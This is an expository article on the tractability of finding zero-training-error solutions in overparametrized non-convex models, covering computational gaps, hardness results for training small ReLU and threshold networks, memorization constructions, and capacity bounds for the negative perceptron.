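# Is It Easy to Find Zero-Training-Error Solutions in Overparametrized Non-Convex Models?

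## Two questions: does a perfect fit exist, and can it be found?

An overparametrized model is a statistical model flexible enough to fit its training data exactly. Engineers routinely train large neural networks, for example, until they make almost no errors on their training data, including the noise in it. They usually search for good parameter values by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. A neural network's error is a non-convex function of its parameters, so it may have many valleys of different depths. No general theorem guarantees that gradient descent ends in the deepest one, though in practice it very often does. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, conjectured that the search succeeds because the models are overparametrized. Successful training shows both that a perfect fit exists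 and that a fast algorithm can find it, so testing the conjecture requires treating these as separate questions.

### Training error and perfect fits

Suppose there are n training examples, each an input x_i with a label y_i, and a model f whose behaviour depends on a vector of parameters θ. A loss function ℓ assigns a cost to each wrong prediction. The training error is the average loss over the examples:

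R(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(y_1; f(x_1; θ)) + … + ℓ(y_n; f(x_n; θ))]

Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2023), in *Tractability from overparametrization*, use a loss whose smallest possible value is zero, so the training error is zero only if the loss on every example is zero. They write ERM_0 for the set of all parameter choices with zero training error (ERM stands for empirical risk minimization, which means minimizing training error). A member of ERM_0 is a zero-training-error solution, or interpolator. The model is overparametrized for a given data set if ERM_0 has at least one member.

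Many authors instead define "overparametrized" by counting. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem as overparametrized when it has more parameters than equations that a perfect fit must satisfy. By a theorem in the paper, for a smooth network and almost any data set, such a problem either has no perfect fits or has perfect fits that form a smooth surface, whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of equations.

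The definition by existence is safer than comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples, because counting can mislead in both directions. In the negative perceptron, a model that will come up repeatedly, the parameters form a vector θ of length one, and every example must satisfy y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ ≥ κ. The margin κ is negative, so bounded errors are acceptable. Because these constraints are inequalities, which are looser than equations, perfect fits can exist with far more examples than parameters. In the other direction, Montanari and Subag (2023), in *Solving systems of Random Equations via First and Second-Order Optimization Algorithms*, study random polynomial equations whose unknowns must form a vector of length one. For one family of cubic equations, they calculate that the limit of solvability is about 0.16 equations per unknown, so a solution requires about six unknowns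 per equation.

### Existing, being findable, and being useful

Montanari and colleagues split the study of such models into four questions: whether ERM_0 is non-empty, whether an efficient algorithm can find a member of it, which member a given algorithm returns, and how well that member predicts new data. They call the first two existence and tractability, and the conjecture about overparametrization concerns how those two are related.

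The last two belong to the study of generalization, meaning accuracy on data outside the training set, which a perfect fit does not determine. When labels are random, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a network can fit all of them and still predict new ones no better than chance. Generalization can fail even in convex problems, and *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) constructs one whose only minimizer of the training error generalizes badly. Classical statistics suggests that any model that fits noise will generalize badly, because extra flexibility makes a model more sensitive to accidents of the sample. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) accordingly describes the good performance of overparametrized networks as entirely unforeseen on the traditional view. Why they generalize is a separate question from tractability,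 which depends only on whether an algorithm can find a perfect fit, even one that generalizes badly.

By the standard definition in computer science, an algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Trying every setting of a model's weights is not efficient. A model with 100 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, already has about 10^30 settings.

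The difficulty of a problem also depends on which inputs the algorithm must handle. In a worst-case problem, it must succeed on every input, including any designed to defeat it. In an average-case problem, the inputs come from a stated probability distribution, and the algorithm may fail on a rare few. The same task can be hard by the first standard and easy by the second. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of random constraint satisfaction problems, which require choosing values for many variables so that a random list of conditions holds. Such problems are NP-hard in the worst case (so a polynomial-time algorithm for all of them would imply P = NP), but random instances become tractable once there are enough free variables per condition. Fitting a model perfectly is a problem of this type, with one condition for each training example.

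### A line of densities

The natural scale for average-case fitting is the constraint density δ = n/d (written α in many papers), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of adjustable parameters or dimensions. A lower δ means a more overparametrized model. In the theory, n and d grow together while δ stays fixed, and a statement holds "with high probability" if its probability tends to one in that limit.

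Two thresholds on this scale correspond to the two questions. The satisfiability threshold δ_s is the density below which zero-training-error solutions exist with high probability and above which they do not. The algorithmic threshold δ_alg is the largest density at which some polynomial-time algorithm finds one. (Montanari and colleagues' formal definitions require only that the probability of success stay above some positive constant. They expect this probability to tend to one below each threshold, but that needs a separate proof.) No algorithm can find a solution that does not exist, so δ_alg cannot exceed δ_s. If it is strictly smaller, the densities in between form a computational gap.

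```
0                       δ_alg                   δ_s
|-----------------------|-----------------------|--------------------> δ = n/d
  easy: an efficient      gap: solutions exist,   no zero-training-
  algorithm finds a       no efficient            error solution
  solution                algorithm finds one     exists

<- more parameters per example          more examples per parameter ->
```

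Any polynomial-time algorithm that finds solutions gives a lower bound on δ_alg. An upper bound is much harder to prove, because it requires ruling out every possible polynomial-time algorithm. For problems whose solutions are easy to check, such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Researchers therefore usually rule out a broad class of algorithms and conjecture that the remaining polynomial-time algorithms fail too. Most evidence for computational gaps has this form.

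### Why convex problems have no hard stretch

A convex problem has no middle range where a perfect fit exists but is hard to find. A function is convex if the straight segment between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. Every local minimum is then a global one, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at a worse minimum. A sum of convex functions is also convex, whatever the number of terms or variables. In least squares, for example, a linear model with d coefficients has to match n numbers. A perfect fit typically exists if d is at least n and typically doesn't if d is smaller, but the same routine finds the best available coefficients in polynomial time either way. Adding parameters changes the value of the minimum, but the search is easy with or without them.

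The perceptron problem can be solved through a convex relaxation when κ ≥ 0, but this approach fails when κ is negative. The original problem is non-convex because θ must have length one, and the vectors of length one form a sphere, which is not a convex set. The relaxation allows all vectors of length at most one, which do form a convex set. If κ ≥ 0 and the solution is non-zero but shorter than one, it can be stretched to length one. This multiplies every projection y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ by a number greater than one, and since the projections are at least zero, none of them decreases. If κ is negative, stretching can break a constraint. With κ = −0.5, a vector of length one half whose projection on some example is −0.4 meets the condition, but at full length the projection becomes −0.8 and the condition fails. The zero vector also satisfies every constraint when κ is negative, so the relaxed problem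 has a solution whether or not the original does.

When a problem is truly non-convex, the standard guarantees are weak. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) notes that classical theory typically ensures convergence only to a stationary point, where the slope of the training error is zero. Such a point may be a spurious local minimum, which no small step improves although a better value exists elsewhere. Extra parameters might help. By the theorem quoted above, each one adds a dimension to the surface of perfect fits, if there is one. The search can end anywhere on that surface, so adding dimensions ought to make it easier to reach. This is only an intuition, because even an enormous surface could lie where downhill paths do not go.

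Some non-convex problems instead become easier with more data. Montanari and colleagues mention phase retrieval and matrix completion, where the task is to recover a hidden signal. With many samples, the training error in these problems comes to resemble a simple bowl with the signal at the bottom. *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization* (2026) derives an explicit ratio of examples to parameters above which the landscape simplifies, judged by how fast the expected number of local minima grows. This does not contradict the conjecture, since the minimum reached in such problems generally has a positive training error. But it does mean that adding parameters cannot make every non-convex fitting problem easier at every density.

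### The conjecture in two strengths

Practitioners have acted on the conjecture for years without needing to state it. Montanari and colleagues report that the usual rule of thumb is to keep adding parameters until stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent that uses a random batch of examples at each step) reaches zero training error. The rule works, but its success is poor evidence about why. When a small network stalls at a positive error, either no perfect fit exists or the algorithm may have missed one. Enlarging the network fixes both problems, so someone who follows the rule could pass through a computational gap without noticing.

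Bartlett and colleagues state the conjecture that fitting is tractable if and only if the model is sufficiently overparametrized. The conjecture's meaning depends on the word "sufficiently", which has two natural readings.

- **Weak form.** Fitting becomes easy at some sufficient level of overparametrization. On the line of densities, δ_alg is greater than zero.
- **Strong form.** Fitting is easy whenever a solution exists. In that case δ_alg = δ_s and there is no gap.

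The strong form is worth taking seriously because it is true of linear classifiers. Finding the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on a given data set is NP-hard in general. But if some linear classifier makes no mistakes, finding one only requires solving n linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time even in the worst case. Bartlett and colleagues attribute this tractability to the model's linear structure, but ask whether it might hold more generally.

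The weak form can be very easy to satisfy, so we learn little from confirming it for a model until we know where δ_alg lies. In the negative perceptron with fewer examples than dimensions and inputs in general position, one can solve the linear equations y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ = 1 for all i and rescale the solution to length one. Every projection is then positive, which is more than a negative margin requires. So δ_alg is at least 1, and the interesting question is how far from 1 toward δ_s an efficient algorithm can get.

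A problem can satisfy the weak form and fail the strong one, and the random equations of Montanari and Subag are the cleanest case so far. Each equation acts as a training example, and the training error is proportional to the average squared amount by which the equations fail to hold. Their 2023 paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that, below an explicit density of equations per unknown, brings this average under any fixed positive level with high probability. In one example, where each equation combines a random constant with a random polynomial of degree ten, the algorithm works up to a density of about 0.35, while solutions should exist up to about 0.41. The second number comes from the replica method, a non-rigorous calculation from physics. With 1,000 unknowns, 300 equations would be easy and 450 impossible, while 380 should have solutions but would be beyond the algorithm's guarantee.

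For equations of very high degree, the gap between the existence of solutions and the ability to find them can be proved without the replica method. In one family of degree p, with a random constant whose variance is γ log p for a fixed γ > 1, Montanari and Subag prove that solutions exist up to a density close to 1/γ, but their algorithm finds them only up to about 4/(γ log p). The ratio of the second density to the first tends to zero as p grows. In *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Solving Random Polynomial Equations*, Montanari and Subag (2026) prove that no Lipschitz algorithm can close this gap. A Lipschitz algorithm is one whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input, suitably scaled. Above the threshold, the squared error of such an algorithm is at least a fixed fraction of the error at a point chosen without looking at the equations.

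Some families of random equations have no gap. For the cubic family mentioned earlier, both thresholds are about 0.16, and the 2023 paper proves that they coincide whenever the higher-degree terms are weak enough compared with the constant and linear ones. The 2026 theorem does not cover every polynomial-time algorithm. Montanari and Subag expect the same threshold to hold for all of them, but this has not been proved.

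## Worst-case hardness, and how extra width removes it

In the worst case, the strong form of the conjecture is false for neural networks. A network with only two hidden units (the units between the inputs and the output) can fit some data sets perfectly, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds such fits in general. Theorems of this kind assume that the network's width (its number of hidden units) does not depend on the data. If the width can grow with the data, fitting becomes easy, and solving one linear system can be enough.

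In a network, the number of inputs d differs from the number of adjustable parameters p, so the constraint density is δ = n/p.

### A three-node network

The classic hardness theorem comes from Blum and Rivest's 1988 paper, *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. It concerns a network with d binary inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node, trained on a number of examples proportional to d. Each node is a threshold unit, which outputs +1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds some constant and −1 if not. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights classify every example correctly is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check. Finding such weights is at least as hard, because an algorithm that quickly found them whenever they existed would also settle whether they exist.

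The proof is a reduction, a fast translation of one problem into another. Blum and Rivest start from an NP-complete puzzle called Set-Splitting: given some items and a list of groups of items, divide the items into two sets so that no group lies entirely in one set. They turn the puzzle into training data with one input per item:

- The origin gets the label +.
- For each item, the point with a 1 in that item's position and 0 elsewhere gets the label −.
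- For each group, the point with 1s in its members' positions gets the label +.

With three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the positive points are 000, 110 and 011, and the negative points are 100, 010 and 001.

Each hidden node corresponds to a plane through this space. Suppose the output is positive only when both hidden nodes are positive. Then neither plane may cut off a positive point from the origin, and each negative point must be cut off by at least one plane. The items cut off by the first plane form one set, and the remaining items form the other. No plane can cut off every member of a group, because it would then also cut off the group's own point, which is positive and is the sum of its members' points. The two sets therefore solve the puzzle. (In the example, they could be {2} and {1, 3}.) Conversely, any solution of the puzzle gives two suitable planes. Six extra training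 points rule out other uses of the output node, so a fast training algorithm would solve every Set-Splitting puzzle.

Blum and Rivest also found a case where a larger model removes the difficulty. Suppose the output node must compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two hidden nodes, so that it is positive when exactly one of them is. Training is still NP-complete if inputs can take three values. But a single threshold unit can fit the same data if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and finding its weights takes only polynomial time. This works because XOR depends only on whether two weighted sums have the same sign, which is given by the sign of their product, and that product is linear in the enlarged set of inputs.

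### One ReLU is easy to fit perfectly, two are not

Most later results concern rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, t) when their weighted sum is t. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, studied functions of the form

f(x) = a_1 · max(0, ⟨w_1, x⟩) + … + a_k · max(0, ⟨w_k, x⟩)

where each a_j is +1 or −1. The width k stays constant while the numbers of inputs and examples grow.

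If k = 1 and a perfect fit exists, finding it is a linear program, with only linear equations and inequalities to satisfy. With a_1 = +1, for example, a positive label y_i requires ⟨w_1, x_i⟩ = y_i, and a label of zero requires ⟨w_1, x_i⟩ ≤ 0. When no perfect fit exists, minimizing the squared error is NP-hard. A single ReLU therefore resembles the linear classifier, which satisfies the strong form of the conjecture. Goel and colleagues prove that, for every constant k ≥ 2, training is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists.

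With two or more ReLUs, a label no longer determines which of them are active (have a positive weighted sum) on an example. Given the full activation pattern, finding the weights would again be a linear program. *A Combinatorial Perspective on the Optimization of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Matena and Raffel) describes an exact algorithm that tries every pattern. With n examples, k ReLUs and d inputs, the number of patterns grows roughly like n^(kd), so the algorithm takes polynomial time only if both k and d are constants. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves that even with only two inputs, deciding whether zero error is possible is NP-hard if the width can grow.

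Accepting a small error helps in some cases. Allowing an error within some factor of the best possible doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero. But if weights and labels are bounded and a perfect fit exists, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues reaches an average squared error of ε in time that is polynomial in n and d for any fixed k and ε, though exponential in roughly k³/ε. Under a standard complexity assumption, they show that an exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable.

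### Training with exact real numbers

A second output seems to make training harder still. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) studies networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs. Deciding whether such a network can fit the data perfectly is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables, with integer coefficients, has a real root. This is true even when the labels take only 13 different values and the number of examples is proportional to the number of hidden units. The problem is therefore ∃ℝ-complete. The class ∃ℝ contains all of NP, and most experts believe it also contains harder problems.

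Their reduction starts from a list of equations in real unknowns, each of the form X + Y = Z or X · Y = 1. For each unknown, a set of training points fixes the network's output along a strip of the input plane, except for one slope, which represents the unknown's value. Where strips cross, one extra training point can force their slopes to satisfy an addition equation. The multiplication equations require both outputs, which share hidden units and so must bend along the same lines. The network can fit all the points if and only if the equations have a solution. The same paper also proves that some data sets of whole numbers can be fit perfectly only with irrational weights.

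No computer stores such weights exactly. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) restrict the weights to fractions that can be written in polynomially many bits. Training ReLU networks of any depth is then NP-complete, so the extra difficulty came from the exact real numbers, and NP-hardness is the more relevant obstacle for these networks in practice. They also prove that training is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, for deep networks whose activation function is a polynomial such as squaring. Squaring roughly doubles the number of digits at each layer, so intermediate values can become too long to write out. This theorem needs an unusual loss function, and their result for a standard loss is somewhat weaker.

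The hardness can also come from the architecture. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved an earlier version of the theorem using networks with many missing connections. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that those instances would be easy to train if the networks were fully connected.

### A random first layer and one linear system

Once a network has as many hidden units as examples, it can fit any labels, provided that no input appears twice with different labels. There is a simple recipe:

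1. Draw the weights w_j and bias b_j of each of m ≥ n hidden units at random, and leave them fixed.
2. Compute every hidden unit's output on every example. This gives an n × m feature matrix Z with entries Z_ij = σ(⟨w_j, x_i⟩ + b_j), where σ is the activation function.
3. Solve the linear system Za = y for the output weights a.

Step 3 succeeds for every list of labels y if Z has rank n, meaning that its n rows are linearly independent. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, prove that n suitable hidden units exist whenever σ is not a polynomial. With a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, almost every random draw works. This is because the determinant of Z (for m = n) is an analytic function of the random weights, and an analytic function that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero with probability one. With ReLUs,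 n random units may not be enough, since a unit that is inactive on every example contributes only a column of zeros, but adding more units fixes this. With polynomial activations, the rank of Z is bounded no matter how many units are added. For example, if σ is squaring and d = 100, every hidden unit computes a quadratic function of the input. These functions form a space of dimension 5,151, so the rank of Z cannot exceed 5,151.

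Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, used this argument to make an early case that over-specified networks (those larger than necessary) are easier to train. Perfect fits are common in such networks because nearly every random first layer allows one. They caution that the argument covers only extremely large networks, which would overfit in any reasonable setting.

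### Baum's construction

Much smaller networks are enough if the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. Baum (1988), in *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons*, showed how to fit any two-valued labels with about n/d threshold units. In the version that Bubeck and colleagues give, the labels are 0 and 1, and each threshold unit outputs 0 or 1:

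1. Take the points with the rarer label, say 1, and divide them into batches of d.
2. For each batch, solve d linear equations to find a hyperplane ⟨u, x⟩ = b through its points. Because of general position, this hyperplane contains no other example.
3. Choose a τ > 0 small enough that every other example has |⟨u, x⟩ − b| > τ. One threshold unit switches on at ⟨u, x⟩ = b − τ and another at b + τ. The first minus the second equals 1 on a thin slab around the hyperplane and 0 elsewhere.
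4. Add up the slabs. The sum is 1 on every point with the rarer label and 0 on all the others.

At most n/2 points have the rarer label, so the network needs at most 2⌈n/(2d)⌉ hidden units, plus possibly one more to swap the labels. Baum also found data sets for which any threshold network needs at least ⌈n/d⌉ units in its first layer, as *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* (2021) notes. So the number of hidden units can't be reduced much in the worst case.

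Bubeck and colleagues extend the construction to arbitrary real labels, using 4⌈n/d⌉ ReLUs. Matena and Raffel need only 2⌈n/(d+1)⌉, about twice the minimum from counting equations and unknowns. The table compares all four methods for n = 1,000 examples with d = 100 inputs. Each hidden unit has 102 parameters: 100 input weights, a bias and an output weight.

| Method | Labels | Hidden units | Parameters p | δ = n/p |
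|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random first layer, linear solve | any real numbers | 1,000 | 102,000 | 0.01 |
| Baum | two values | 10 | 1,020 | 0.98 |
| Bubeck and colleagues | any real numbers | 40 | 4,080 | 0.25 |
| Matena and Raffel | any real numbers | 20 | 2,040 | 0.49 |

The first method leaves 101,000 parameters at their random values and solves a system of 1,000 equations for the other 1,000. Baum's method solves at most five systems of 100 equations each. It uses a hundredth of the parameters and is also faster.

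The parameter count alone therefore does not determine how hard fitting is. The hardness theorems also depend on an architecture fixed in advance and on data designed to be difficult. One building block in Froese and Hertrich's proof places 13 points on a single line in the plane, whereas data in general position would have at most two points on any line. But Matena and Raffel prove that minimizing the error of a single ReLU remains NP-hard even for data in general position.

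These quick constructions only memorize. On random data, Bubeck and colleagues estimate that the total weight of their ReLU version of Baum's network, a measure of how sharply its output can vary, is at least of order n²/√d. The best possible order for approximate memorization is about √n. In the example above, these are 100,000 and about 32, ignoring constants. Prediction can also remain hard even with a free choice of architecture. Livni and colleagues report that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm of any kind can always learn to predict new examples, even when a small two-layer network generated the labels.

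### Intermediate widths

*Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, Dey and Lan, 2018) proves that when the output node is also a ReLU, reaching zero error is NP-hard with two hidden units but takes polynomial time with n. The paper leaves open the complexity at widths in between. For ordinary networks with two outputs, the theorem of Bertschinger and colleagues shows that training can remain hard up to a width that is a constant fraction of n. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the fewest hidden neurons that suffice in such networks is NP-hard, even with a single input. In practice, it's therefore easier to choose a width that is clearly too large.

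Livni and colleagues tested the effect of width with stochastic gradient descent. They labelled random 150-dimensional inputs using a random network with 60 hidden ReLUs, then trained new networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden units. The wider networks converged much faster. Even the smallest could represent the labelling network, so a perfect fit existed at all four widths, and the improvement came from easier search. The usual practice of enlarging a network until it fits cannot show this, because it doesn't separate whether a solution exists from how easy it is to find. But this was a single experiment on artificial data, and it measured training speed without identifying a threshold width.

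Matena and Raffel ran a similar test on 72 examples with 8 inputs, labelled by a network with 8 hidden ReLUs. They fixed a random activation pattern and solved the resulting convex problem. This gave good fits once the new network had at least four times as many hidden units as the original. Gradient descent, which can change the pattern during training, found reasonably good fits at smaller widths, so it seems to do part of the search over patterns. On small artificial problems, though, a greedy search designed for that purpose did better.

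## The negative perceptron: when solutions exist

The negative perceptron is one of the simplest non-convex fitting problems. With high probability, at a margin of κ = −1.5, a perfect fit exists up to at least 15 examples per dimension and none exists above about 37. A later calculation puts the satisfiability threshold δ_s near 36.4. Any test of the conjecture on this model needs these limits to distinguish an algorithm's failure from a lack of solutions.

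### The model

Montanari and colleagues draw n inputs x_i in d dimensions, whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. They choose each label y_i by a fair coin toss. A solution is a unit vector θ that satisfies y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ ≥ κ for every i.

For any fixed θ, each projection y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩ is a standard Gaussian variable, written G below. So θ violates a given constraint with probability Φ(κ), where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function. This probability is 6.7% at κ = −1.5 and 0.13% at κ = −3.

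Random labels let us study fitting separately from generalization, but negative margins can also arise when the labels reflect a real signal. Suppose some direction separates two classes with margin κ_0, but measurement noise moves each input by up to r_0, where r_0 is larger than κ_0. The same direction then guarantees only the negative margin κ_0 − r_0. Montanari and colleagues, however, chose the model to study non-convex fitting in general, not for a particular application.

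### The longest vector in a polytope

The relaxation from a sphere to a ball works only when κ ≥ 0. When κ is negative, substituting ξ = θ/|κ| turns the constraints into −y_i⟨x_i, ξ⟩ ≤ 1. These define a polytope, a region with flat sides, that contains the origin. A solution exists exactly when this polytope contains a vector of length at least 1/|κ|, because a longer vector can be shrunk to that length without leaving the polytope. If the longest vector in the polytope has length R, the best achievable margin is −1/R.

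For a positive margin, the corresponding task is to find the shortest vector in a polytope that does not contain the origin. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The longest vector is much harder to find. It lies at a corner of the polytope, and a corner can be farther from the origin than all of its neighbours without being the farthest overall. A polytope in high dimensions can have exponentially many corners, so checking them all is impractical.

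### Caps cut from a sphere

Another way to picture the problem is to start with the whole sphere of unit vectors and remove those that violate each example's constraint. The vectors removed for example i form a spherical cap centred on the direction of −y_i x_i, and the solutions are the vectors outside all n caps. With d = 10,000 and κ = −3, each cap extends about 88 degrees from its centre, almost as far as a hemisphere, yet it covers only 0.13% of the sphere, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies close to the equator.

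The solution set can split into many separate pieces when κ < 0, because each constraint allows more than a hemisphere. This can't happen when κ ≥ 0, since each constraint then allows at most a hemisphere, and the overlap of such regions is always in one piece.

Franz and Parisi noticed in 2016 that the same picture describes packed spheres. If n hard balls sit at fixed random positions on the sphere, each with half the angular radius of a cap, the uncovered region is the set of places where the centre of one more ball of the same size can go. Raising κ towards zero makes all the balls grow until no free place is left, which physicists call jamming. This simplifies a real packing, where every ball can move, but Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) report in *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* that replica calculations for the perceptron at jamming gave the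 same critical exponents as for hard spheres in infinite dimensions.

### Cover's threshold and the replica formula

Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that δ_s = 2 at κ = 0. He counted the labellings of n points in general position that a plane through the origin can separate. The separable fraction of all 2^n labellings equals the probability that n − 1 fair coin tosses give at most d − 1 heads, which is exactly one half at n = 2d. With d = 100, about 93% of labellings are separable at n = 180 but only about 9% at n = 220, and the drop becomes sharper as d grows.

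In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner extended this to other margins with the replica method. The quantity of interest is the volume Z of the set of solutions, and in particular its typical size, which the average of log Z describes. That average is hard to compute directly, so the method takes a detour:

1. Compute the average of Z^r for a whole number r. This describes r copies of θ, called replicas, that all have to satisfy the same random constraints.
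2. Write the result in terms of the overlaps between pairs of replicas.
3. Assume some pattern for these overlaps. The simplest assumption, replica symmetry, is that every pair has the same overlap q.
4. Treat r as a continuous number and let it go to zero, where (Z^r − 1)/r tends to log Z.

The last two steps have no general justification, which is why the method is not rigorous. As δ increases, the solutions shrink into a smaller region and q rises. The predicted threshold is the density at which q reaches one:

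δ_RS(κ) = 1 / E[(κ − G)_+²]

Here (a)_+ means a if a is positive and zero otherwise, so the denominator is the average squared amount by which a random projection violates its constraint. At κ = 0 the denominator is one half, so the formula gives Cover's threshold of 2.

Mathematicians later proved that this formula is correct for all κ ≥ 0. For negative κ it is only an upper bound. *Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity* (Stojnic, 2023) recounts that Michel Talagrand conjectured this bound and Mihailo Stojnic proved it in 2013. The formula is not exact for negative κ because it uses one overlap value to describe a solution set that has broken into pieces, and two solutions in the same piece are more alike than two in different pieces. Physicists then use "replica symmetry breaking", which allows two overlap values at the first step, more at later steps,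 and a continuous range in the full version.

Baldassi and colleagues used the two-value version to compute a lower threshold curve for negative margins. In their summary, when κ is sufficiently negative, typical solutions first separate into clusters as δ grows. Then a few clusters come to dominate, and finally the clusters split into a hierarchy of smaller ones.

### How many constraints fit on the sphere

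A rough estimate needs none of this machinery. A fixed θ satisfies all n constraints with probability (1 − Φ(κ))^n. One might guess that solutions disappear when this probability becomes exponentially small in d, which happens when n/d is some constant divided by Φ(κ). Montanari and colleagues prove that this guess is nearly right but misses a logarithm. For random labels,

δ_s(κ) = (1 + o(1)) · log|κ| / Φ(κ)  as κ → −∞,

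where o(1) stands for a correction that vanishes in the limit.

The logarithm comes from counting the candidate vectors θ. A projection that falls below a very negative κ usually misses it by only about 1/|κ|, so moving θ by much less than 1/|κ| changes few of the constraints that it violates. At this resolution the sphere contains roughly |κ|^d distinct candidates, and each satisfies all n constraints with probability of about e^(−nΦ(κ)). The expected number of solutions among them falls below one when nΦ(κ) exceeds d·log|κ|, which gives the formula above. This estimate is heuristic, and the proof needs a separate argument for each direction.

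By comparison, the replica-symmetric bound grows like κ²/(2Φ(κ)). It is too large by a factor that itself grows without limit.

Montanari and colleagues prove a similar formula for noisy labels that depend on a hidden direction, so this behaviour does not require random labels. If the probability of a positive label is a logistic function of the projection on that direction, δ_s is larger than for random labels by a factor of about e^|κ|/4 for very negative κ. The hidden direction makes the data easier to fit, but the formula still contains log|κ|.

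### Why solutions exist: a weighted second moment

The lower bound on δ_s uses the second moment method. Suppose that Z is a random quantity that is never negative and is positive only if a solution exists. The Paley–Zygmund inequality then says that

P(a solution exists) ≥ (E[Z])² / E[Z²].

So it is enough to find a Z for which E[Z²] is not much larger than (E[Z])². The volume of the solution set, the natural choice for Z, does not meet this condition, because its E[Z²] is exponentially larger than (E[Z])² at every density above zero.

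The reason is that pairs of vectors with some positive overlap dominate E[Z²], which is an average over all pairs. Two factors determine how much the pairs with overlap q contribute. The first is the share of pairs with that overlap, roughly (1 − q²)^(d/2), whose logarithm falls quadratically as q moves away from zero. The second is the probability that both vectors satisfy all n constraints. Its logarithm grows linearly in q when q is small, because similar vectors tend to satisfy the same constraints. For small enough positive q, the linear increase exceeds the quadratic decrease, however few constraints there are.

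The overlap is positive because the vectors y_i x_i in every data set have a sum that points in some direction, and a vector θ with a positive component in that direction has larger projections onto them on average. Solutions share this component, so they resemble one another, and the volume of the solution set varies enormously between data sets.

Montanari and colleagues remove the lean by weighting. They multiply the contribution of each solution by exp(−c·y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩) for every example i, which gives less weight to solutions with large projections. The constant c must satisfy

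c · (1 − Φ(κ + c)) = φ(κ + c),

where φ is the Gaussian density. With this choice the average projection under the weights is exactly zero, and so the linear term disappears. The required weight is surprisingly small. At κ = −1.5, c is about 0.19, and at κ = −3 it is only about 0.0045, so a projection of −3 gets less than 3% more weight than a projection of +3. Over many thousands of examples this is enough.

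With the linear term gone, the loss and the gain are both quadratic near q = 0, and the loss is larger as long as δ is not too high. The lower bound δ_lb is the largest density at which q = 0 dominates every other overlap, including those near one. At κ = −3, the first overlap to overtake zero is close to 0.9, so the argument eventually fails because of nearly parallel pairs. Below δ_lb, the ratio in the inequality stays above a positive constant, and so does the probability of a solution. A further argument shows that this probability is nearly one, because the smallest achievable violation varies little between data sets.

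### Why solutions run out: Gordon's inequality in an exponential

If θ could take only finitely many values, we could easily bound δ_s from above by computing the expected number of solutions and finding where it drops to zero. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) does this for weights restricted to +1 or −1. The expected number is 2^d · (1 − Φ(κ))^n, so solutions disappear when n/d exceeds log 2 / (−log(1 − Φ(κ))), which is about 10 at κ = −1.5. This method fails on the sphere because solutions can still exist when their expected volume is tiny.

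Montanari and colleagues instead measure the smallest unavoidable violation:

ξ = min over θ of max over λ of (1/√d) · Σ λ_i (κ − y_i⟨x_i, θ⟩)

Here θ has length one, and λ is a list of n non-negative weights whose squares add up to one. If θ violates any constraint, some choice of λ makes the sum positive. So a solution exists exactly when ξ ≤ 0, and the task is to show that ξ is positive.

The difficulty is that ξ depends on n × d random numbers at once. Gordon's comparison inequality replaces them with two independent Gaussian vectors, h with n entries and g with d entries. Apart from an extra random term z/√d, where z is one more Gaussian number, ξ tends to be at least as large as

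ξ′ = ‖(κ − h)_+‖/√d − ‖g‖/√d.

The first part is the total violation of n independent random projections, typically √(δ · E[(κ − G)_+²]). The second part is how much a good choice of θ can reduce that violation, typically 1. The difference is positive when δ exceeds 1/E[(κ − G)_+²], which rigorously proves that the replica-symmetric formula is an upper bound.

Stojnic had already improved on this in another 2013 paper by applying Gordon's inequality to an exponential of ξ, and Montanari and colleagues proved that the improved bound has the right behaviour for very negative κ. For any c ≥ 0,

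P(a solution exists) ≤ E[exp(−cξ′)] / E[exp(−cz/√d)].

The term z/√d is far too small to affect typical values, so the ordinary argument gets nothing from it. But if c grows in proportion to d, the denominator is exponentially large in d, and dividing by it can tighten the bound considerably. After one chooses the best c, the result simplifies to

δ_ub(κ) = min over u > 1 of log u / (−log E[exp(−½(u² − 1)(κ − G)_+²)]).

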